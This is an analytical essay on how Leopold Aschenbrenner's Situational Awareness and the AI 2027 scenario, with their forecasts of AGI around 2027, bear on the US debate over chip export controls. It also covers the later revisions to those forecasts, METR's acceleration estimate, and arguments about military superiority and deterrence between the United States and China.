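# How essays predicting AGI by 2027 entered the US debate on chip export controls

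## The essays, their authors and the chip controls already in place

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make those chips. Part of the debate over these restrictions is about timing. If AI that can match skilled human workers is only a few years away, and if the country that builds it first gains a lasting military advantage, then even a short delay in China's access to chips could matter a great deal. *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is the best-known statement of those two premises. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young German-born researcher, put this 165-page series of essays online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed him.

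In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2027. AGI means AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human across most fields, and Aschenbrenner cared most about the work of an AI researcher. He argued that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. This would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and give a decisive economic and military advantage. He also argued that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to the Chinese Communist Party. He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. No chapter title or summary in the series mentions export controls.

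Aschenbrenner wrote that the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge in the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco. He did not present it as a disclosure of OpenAI's internal information. An AI governance expert told Goldman (2025), who profiled Aschenbrenner for Fortune magazine, that he had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. This makes the essay's influence harder to trace, because a politician or company that reasons as Aschenbrenner did may have picked up the reasoning from somebody else.

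One essay dominates the 2024 writing by former AI staff, though people sometimes speak as if there were many such essays. In the week it appeared, a group of current and former OpenAI employees issued a statement, but it asked for stronger whistleblower protection and was not about chips or China. Transformer also reported the statement in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

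### Why OpenAI dismissed him

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, after working at a charitable fund that collapsed along with its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At OpenAI he was on the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. The standard method at the time relied on people rating a model's answers. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that this method stops working once a model produces something no rater can follow, such as a million lines of code.

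In 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models with the same processing power. A few colleagues and managers told him the memo was helpful. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, and OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning.

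OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. By his own account to Patel, the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year horizon for the Superalignment work. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. But he maintained that the memo was the deciding factor, saying OpenAI had told him that the earlier warning was the reason for "a firing and not a warning". He turned down close to $1 million in equity rather than sign a non-disclosure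 agreement.

OpenAI denies the connection. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. Her statement appeared in a New York Times story that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Both sides give a leak as the official reason, but they disagree about whether the document held anything sensitive and whether the memo counted against him. Aschenbrenner's account is much more detailed than OpenAI's brief public replies, but it is only one side's account.

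The dates also conflict. The New York Times reporters linked the memo to a breach in early 2023, when a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology, but not the code. Aschenbrenner said the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he already worked at OpenAI. OpenAI said, in a fuller statement that TheBlaze printed, that it had dealt with the breach and told its board "before he joined the company". Either he meant a different incident or one side has the order of events wrong.

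His job gave him first-hand knowledge of how one laboratory guarded its secrets, which is a reason to take that part of the essay seriously, but it gave him no comparable knowledge of Chinese chipmaking or American export licensing.

### The fund that took the essay's name

In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner also announced an investment firm. Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, invested early, as did the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He wanted returns and an independent position from which to speak publicly and advise "important actors". He said an investor could perhaps make a hundred times the original stake if markets priced in AGI tomorrow. He therefore stood to gain if investors came to share the essay's view. Axios noted this at the time in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, calling him "not a disinterested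 party".

The fund, Situational Awareness LP, managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reported that concentrated bets on memory-chip and data-centre companies had taken it to $45 billion by the start of July 2026. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the fund's borrowing at three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. Aschenbrenner had told Patel two years earlier that "not blowing up is task number one and two". When technology shares slid in late July, banks demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund, then bought most of the publicly traded holdings at more than 10% below market value, leaving the fund with about $10 billion.

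The Free Press put the loss at roughly $35 billion over two weeks. That matches the fall in assets, from $45 billion to about $10 billion, also given in a wire story carried by NDTV, *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. It fits less well with the 67% loss for July that the fund reported to its investors, since 67% of $45 billion is about $30 billion. CTech, citing Reuters, applied the same percentage to a public share portfolio of about $16 billion. The fall in assets is well documented, but it is less clear how much of it was investors' money. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reported that the fund was still up 88.5% from January through September, despite a 65% loss in the third quarter. In the November 2026 letter that Dina describes, Aschenbrenner also told investors to expect superintelligence in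 2028.

Aschenbrenner has financial interests on both sides of the export control debate. His fund invested heavily in chip companies, which lose sales when the US government closes the Chinese market to them. The fund also kept a stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need those chips. In August 2026 he married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive and one of the people he had thanked in the essay.

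### *AI 2027* and the writings of Dario Amodei

Discussions of AGI and China often put two other bodies of writing next to the 2024 essay. One is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published on 3 April 2025 that centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student. They tested the story in about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows.

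Aschenbrenner wanted his essay to prompt the American government to act. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* and that the scenario was not a recommendation. The title has misled people about the forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later.

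Dario Amodei also once worked at OpenAI, but he left to co-found Anthropic and has written on AI and China as its serving chief executive, not as a former insider breaking with an employer. His essays include *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argues for chip controls directly and in strong terms. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, quoted him comparing chip exports to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam also wrote that chipmakers profit from sales to China, whereas AI developers compete against the Chinese firms that would use the hardware. Amodei may therefore be calling for tighter controls out of conviction, commercial interest or both.

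### How a few countries can control advanced chips

Export controls are rules that require a licence to sell listed goods to certain countries, or forbid the sale. They work best on physical goods that are hard to make, such as advanced AI chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Developers need them in bulk for training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data, and for inference, when the finished model is used.

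Very few companies can produce these chips. As Khawam explained, American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design them, TSMC in Taiwan leads in manufacturing them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the factory equipment. A government with influence over any of these stages can interrupt supply. Washington has direct authority over the designers and some of the equipment. It also claims jurisdiction over certain chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan has to follow American rules to keep using American tools and software.

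A licence requirement on chips does nothing to protect model weights or algorithmic secrets. A thief can copy weights over a network, and a researcher who changes jobs takes the methods along. Aschenbrenner told Patel that China might only need to offer somebody $100 million. However, a developer who has stolen a model still needs chips to run it for many users.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

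The Commerce Department began by notifying Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022 that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, then issued general rules on 7 October in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau added advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to the control list and required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers.

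The same package also targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any Chinese factory producing logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), and similar thresholds applied to memory chips. The bureau would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories by default and judge applications for foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help with production at any of these factories.

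The bureau justified the controls by saying that China used these chips and computers to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, said China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", and connected its computing power with the surveillance of its own citizens and the modernisation of its forces. The announcement does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

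A year later the department tightened the rules. The 2022 thresholds had covered both how fast chips calculate and how fast they exchange data, and Nvidia had responded by selling China versions with slower connections. The revised thresholds would be based on computing power alone, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying the update would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List of organisations subject to special licence requirements. The stated purpose was still to address the national security concerns posed by China's military modernisation, according to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions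 on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fall below the new limits.

Aschenbrenner published his essay twenty months after the first set of rules and more than seven months after the second, so it can't have influenced either. It could only have affected later decisions, including the Trump administration's in 2025 to allow some chip exports. Officials may have had motives beyond the ones they announced, and the idea of using chips to control AI was already circulating. Kokotajlo had forecast sweeping controls on AI chips in a scenario he wrote in August 2021, fourteen months before the Commerce Department imposed them.

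## How the essays reached 2027, and how that forecast stands

Aschenbrenner reached 2027 by extending trend lines. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimated how much the inputs to AI would grow between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the end of 2027. He then judged what a model built on those inputs could do. He measured growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a tenfold increase. Growth of half an OOM a year is about threefold a year, or tenfold every two years.

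### Counting the OOMs

One input is compute, the processing power used to train a model. For about fifteen years, the compute in the largest training runs had grown by roughly 0.5 OOM a year, mainly because companies kept spending more on chips. The other input is better algorithms. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute helps as much as having ten times more compute, so Aschenbrenner multiplied the two inputs and called the product effective compute. He put algorithmic progress at 0.5 OOM a year as well, based on a 2022 study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu and on similar but less certain estimates for language models by the research group Epoch AI.

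Together, the two rates amount to a factor of ten a year. Four years at that pace gives 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, while the essay's headline figure is 100,000 times.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Both trends continued for four years | The essay's forecast (2023–2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
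| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 4 OOMs (10,000 times) | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 (100,000 times) |

The difference is in the compute row. Aschenbrenner thought two more orders of magnitude (OOMs) very likely and three plausible. Only the third OOM, which would take a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, brings the total across all rows to five. Without it, the trends fall short of the jump he predicted, which was as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He wrote that the forecast required only a belief in "straight lines on a graph", but his best guess also requires spending to rise faster than its trend line.

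He left a further source of progress, "unhobbling", out of the sum because he could not measure it on the same scale. It means changes that let people get more out of an existing model. He estimated that prompting a model to work through a problem step by step helped more on mathematics than a tenfold increase in compute. On a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while the coding agent Devin, which adds planning and error-checking software to a model, solved between 14% and 23%.

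Aschenbrenner compared the models of 2024 to a clever employee five minutes into a new job. They didn't know the company, could barely use a computer and could not think for long. GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would equal months. Research on the board game Hex had found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute during play could replace one OOM of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, four OOMs more thinking would be worth about three OOMs more training. He expected that by 2027 the chatbot would have become something like a remote colleague who could work independently for weeks and finish a project.

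The last step, from effective compute to ability, relies on an analogy rather than a calculation. Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that an equal jump should lead to models that outperform experts with doctorates. He admitted that the comparison was flawed and the error bars large. He also said progress might stall because developers were running out of internet text, and training on the same text repeatedly helps only up to a point. He expected laboratories to find a way around this "data wall", partly because deep learning had got past earlier supposed walls.

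### From an automated researcher to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner thought the most important job to automate was AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimated how many automated researchers could run on the chips available in 2027. He assumed tens of millions of GPUs at a cost of about $1 an hour each. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the fleet could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, which makes the fleet equivalent to nearly 200 million people. After he set half the chips aside for experiments, about 100 million remained.

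Aschenbrenner assumed that a million times more research effort would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold. New ideas need testing, tests need compute, and the automated researchers would have no more compute than the humans they replaced. He still expected a tenfold speed-up because they would make fewer mistakes and choose better experiments. In this "intelligence explosion", he thought they could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which is five orders of magnitude at the existing rate of half an order of magnitude a year.

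Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, probably because they lack compute. If so, 100 million extra researchers would mostly wait for their experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner answered that many academics work on other problems and don't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. Both points are fair, but they don't show that researchers who knew those methods could get ten times as much from the same chips.

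A second objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner replied with a rough calculation that algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years while the research staff at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold, so progress was outpacing the growth in research effort. The calculation attributes the whole gain to researchers, but laboratories also had far more compute for experiments by the end of those four years, which must account for some of it.

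He also allowed for a slower course. In 2026 or 2027, AI systems working as engineers, but with blind spots, would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times. A year later, systems able to do more than 90% of a researcher's job would speed up progress at least threefold. In 2028 or 2029, progress would become ten times faster than before, and superintelligence would arrive with it.

### The objections of August 2024

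Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, that the essay rested on several leaps of faith. He thought solving the problems involved would take new tools and more than three years, though he did not call any of them unsolvable.

Kannegieter's claim that language models cannot reason has fared worst. He pointed out that the best score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was 43%, against a human average of 84%, and that GPT-4 failed at arithmetic with long numbers. He concluded that models match patterns and would fail wherever the answer was not in their training data. He also doubted that step-by-step prompting would help, since a model still had to pick the right steps. Developers then trained models to pick them by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in a correct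 answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this raised one model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without any further training on text. AI systems have since settled open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have been in their training data.

The same method partly weakened the objection about data. A model can practise on mathematics and code without new internet text, because a computer can check the result. Kannegieter had noted that most tasks lack the clear measure of success found in Go, the game Aschenbrenner had used as a model for AI that learns by practice. This remains a serious difficulty, since judging whether a research question is worth a year's work is much harder than checking a proof.

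Kannegieter also thought that nobody could use AI for research until it stopped making things up. Models still make things up, but laboratories use them for research anyway, with tests and human reviewers to catch errors. His criticism of the school comparison still stands. Models don't fit on a single scale from preschooler to professor, because a model may surpass experts at one task and fail at another that a teenager finds easy. It is more practical to drop the comparison and ask whether an AI can do a particular job.

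### How *AI 2027* arrived at the same year

Kokotajlo and colleagues used a more specific target in *AI 2027*. Their quantitative forecast drew on "time horizons", a measure developed by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. METR times how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, such as 80%. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could automate coding, and separately modelled how fast AI would progress after that. This method doesn't rely on Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to school students, but nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded this and added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based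 on revenue.

Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, 2027 was still the most likely year but no longer the median. Forecasts of this kind have a long tail, so someone can consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still think it more likely than not that AGI will come later.

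The forecasts then moved later. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Some news articles presented the change since *AI 2027* as a dramatic retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that their estimates had shifted gradually. A few months later Kokotajlo brought his date forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

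### Spending, revenue and capability against the forecasts

Investment in AI has grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected. He put the worldwide total at about $150 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. Some of that spending is for things other than AI, but the figures also leave out every other company and government.

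The largest single training runs have not grown as fast as spending. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have taken the biggest cluster from 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 to about 300,000 in mid-2025 and a million in 2026. The 2024 figure was right. Elon Musk's company xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s that July, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its next model on an even larger one. By June 2025, however, no company had disclosed a run on close to 300,000. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that no laboratory had yet done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though they stressed how little outsiders know. Companies are still planning much larger sites. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Meta ordered ten gas plants for its planned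 7.5-gigawatt Hyperion data centre.

OpenAI's revenue has come close to the forecasts. Aschenbrenner noted that its annualized revenue had reached $2 billion in February 2024 and was doubling roughly every six months, which implied about $10 billion by early 2025. OpenAI reported reaching that level in June 2025, a few months later than implied. By the end of the year, annualized revenue was about $20 billion, compared with the $18 billion *AI 2027* had predicted. It had grown tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six and a half months.

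Capability is harder to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026 using newer data. The figure depends on the weighting. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. Time horizons for coding were almost exactly on the path their original model implied, but well behind a steeper curve they had published by mistake. AI was also helping less with software research than they had expected, mainly because they had overestimated how much it helped at the start. Most of the scenario's descriptions of the world were on schedule, including its description of agents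 that could book a trip but had few users.

The two authors were assessing their own predictions, but the result was poor enough that bias in their favor seems unlikely. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff they had predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it somewhat later still because they thought growth in compute and staff would slow.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

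In November 2026, METR published an estimate that led many forecasters to bring their dates forward. Its staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) shortened this to "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. Models can practise most easily on such tasks, so the estimate is weaker evidence about the parts of research where Kannegieter's doubts still apply.

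METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

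Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way. Its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

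In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out what the estimate would mean for their own forecasts. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although progress on the scenario's other measures had been behind schedule only months before. Their own model had been badly wrong, giving less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

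All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Simple extrapolations of several measures gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's figures, the median date was February 2027, but that model had just clearly failed, so it is weak support for such a precise date.

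### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's letter to investors followed two weeks later, on 24 November. 晓静 (2026) described it in detail on Tencent's news site, in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. In it, he forecasts that 2027 will bring two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three, and that superintelligence will arrive in 2028. He also expects the leading laboratories to earn more than $1 trillion a year in total by the end of 2027. This forecast is very close to the slower course he described in 2024, with progress at three times the old speed in 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence in 2028 or 2029, although Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, called it bolder than the last. METR's estimate for October 2026 is also around the 1.5 to 2 times that he had tentatively expected at this stage. He had applied that range to the speed of work, and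 Lifland and colleagues argue that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

To support this, the letter describes how much work AI now does at the laboratories. Anthropic's agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and its engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. At OpenAI, agents work about eight days for each human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. These numbers measure activity rather than progress. Aschenbrenner himself estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. If 45 times as much code comes with only a doubling in the pace of progress, then a shortage of code was not the main limit on progress, which is roughly what Bradbury's objection predicts.

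The letter and the AI Futures Project's update both rely on METR's estimate, so they do not independently confirm each other. Aschenbrenner's fund also has a large stake in Anthropic, the company whose acceleration he cites.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought it was too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at "under 50% to happen, but not so far under 50%". He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he said he expected it by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics.

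Ege Erdil is among those who expect a much longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil co-wrote the study of image recognition behind Aschenbrenner's figure for algorithmic progress, so he does not doubt that the trend is real. Even his 2040 date is early by the standards of 2024, when Kannegieter cited a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2060 for the automation of AI research and after 2100 for the full automation of labour.

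### What would settle it

Aschenbrenner defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he set the end of 2027 as the date. Lifland and colleagues have a similar milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecast will have come true if a leading laboratory reaches that point by 31 December 2027. A system that does 90% of the job while people handle the rest would not count, however much it speeds up the work.

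If AGI narrowly missed the 2027 date, that would be little evidence about whether the forecast was reasonable, because Aschenbrenner called the date "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability. He makes a stronger claim in an addendum, where he argues that growth in spending, chips and algorithms must slow after the early 2030s, because budgets cannot keep multiplying and researchers will have found the easy improvements. He concludes that AGI will most likely arrive this decade, and that if it does not, it may be a long way off. If effective compute had grown by five or more extra orders of magnitude (OOMs) by 2032 and human researchers were still in charge of the work, that would be strong evidence against his method, because the inputs would have grown as he predicted without producing the ability he inferred from them. The forecast would not be tested if governments or companies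 deliberately slowed development.

The public may not be able to tell when AGI arrives. Benchmarks cannot show whether a laboratory still needs its researchers, and in 2026 Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that came closest to showing this.

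## Why superintelligence was said to decide the contest with China

An early date for AGI does not by itself tell a government how to treat China. Aschenbrenner supplied the connection in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His argument there has five premises:

1. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military research into less than a decade.
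2. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could therefore be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.
3. The leader could probably destroy even a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.
4. A treaty to limit the race would be unstable, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it.
5. The United States and its allies therefore need a lead of about two years, both to win and to have time to make superintelligence safe.

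### What the Gulf War comparison supports

Aschenbrenner chose the Gulf War because the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He put its technological lead at 20 to 30 years, mostly in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The example does show that one army can rout another with equipment only a generation newer.

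The Gulf War is a less helpful guide to turning a lead in AI into advanced military equipment. The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, and its aircraft bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, so even this victory fell short of the "complete dominance" that Aschenbrenner expected from superintelligence.

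The conversion from years of AI lead to years of military lead is also rough. If a century of progress takes just under a decade, each year brings slightly more than ten years of progress. An AI lead of two or three years would then match the coalition's military lead of 20 to 30 years, but a one-year lead would not.

The argument also assumes that armies receive new weapons as fast as researchers design them. The political scientist James Fearon disputed this in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays. He argued that even with a brilliant design for drone swarms, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and teach an army to use the result. Aschenbrenner expected robots to do much of this work and thought economies might grow by tens of per cent a year. But at 30% a year,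 a two-year head start would make a country's economy only about 70% larger than that of an otherwise equal rival. A lead could matter sooner in hacking, which needs no factories, and Aschenbrenner suggested that superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's forces.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would fail

Because China has nuclear weapons, battlefield superiority would not be enough to decide the contest. Aschenbrenner thought better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He cited Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles. At that rate three would still get through, and they could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads.

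Fearon objected that a country can deter an attacker if it can destroy a few of the attacker's cities, so the attacker has to get almost everything right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. A country that saw missile defences improving could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon concluded that reaching AGI first was unlikely to bring a military leap that would justify panic. He worried more that AGI would help terrorists and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

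Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answered that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compared people guessing what superintelligence could do to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. But he has the better case on the methods Aschenbrenner listed, because a government would need near certainty before it risked its own cities. Aschenbrenner had called a disarming strike likely, but nobody has evidence about methods that nobody has thought of, so they only make such a strike possible. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also calls a first-mover "wonder weapon" possible.

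### Whether a rival would wait to lose

A government may act on the fear of losing its deterrent even if the fear is mistaken. Aschenbrenner recognised this in a footnote, where he wrote that countries would have a big incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before someone pulled irreversibly ahead. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses because it knew it had lost.

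The weak point of the offer is its timing. China would receive it just when Chinese leaders had the most reason to strike, and they would have to trust a promise that the United States could soon break without penalty.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argued that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The state would begin with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps to missile strikes on data centres. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. The paper called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that the threat of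 sabotage could stop either side from trying for a monopoly.

It is unclear whether such threats would work. Rendall and colleagues doubted that cyberattacks would be enough, and found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that seemed harmless. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues thought war more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more worried. He noted in the Perry World House collection that the ideas and agreements that kept the Cold War stable took a long time to develop, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

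Whether Chinese leaders would risk a war depends heavily on what they think defeat would mean. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* begins with the premise that they would expect to be "near-totally disempowered", meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If they expected only to grow poorer than the United States, they would have much less reason to take that risk.

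### The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

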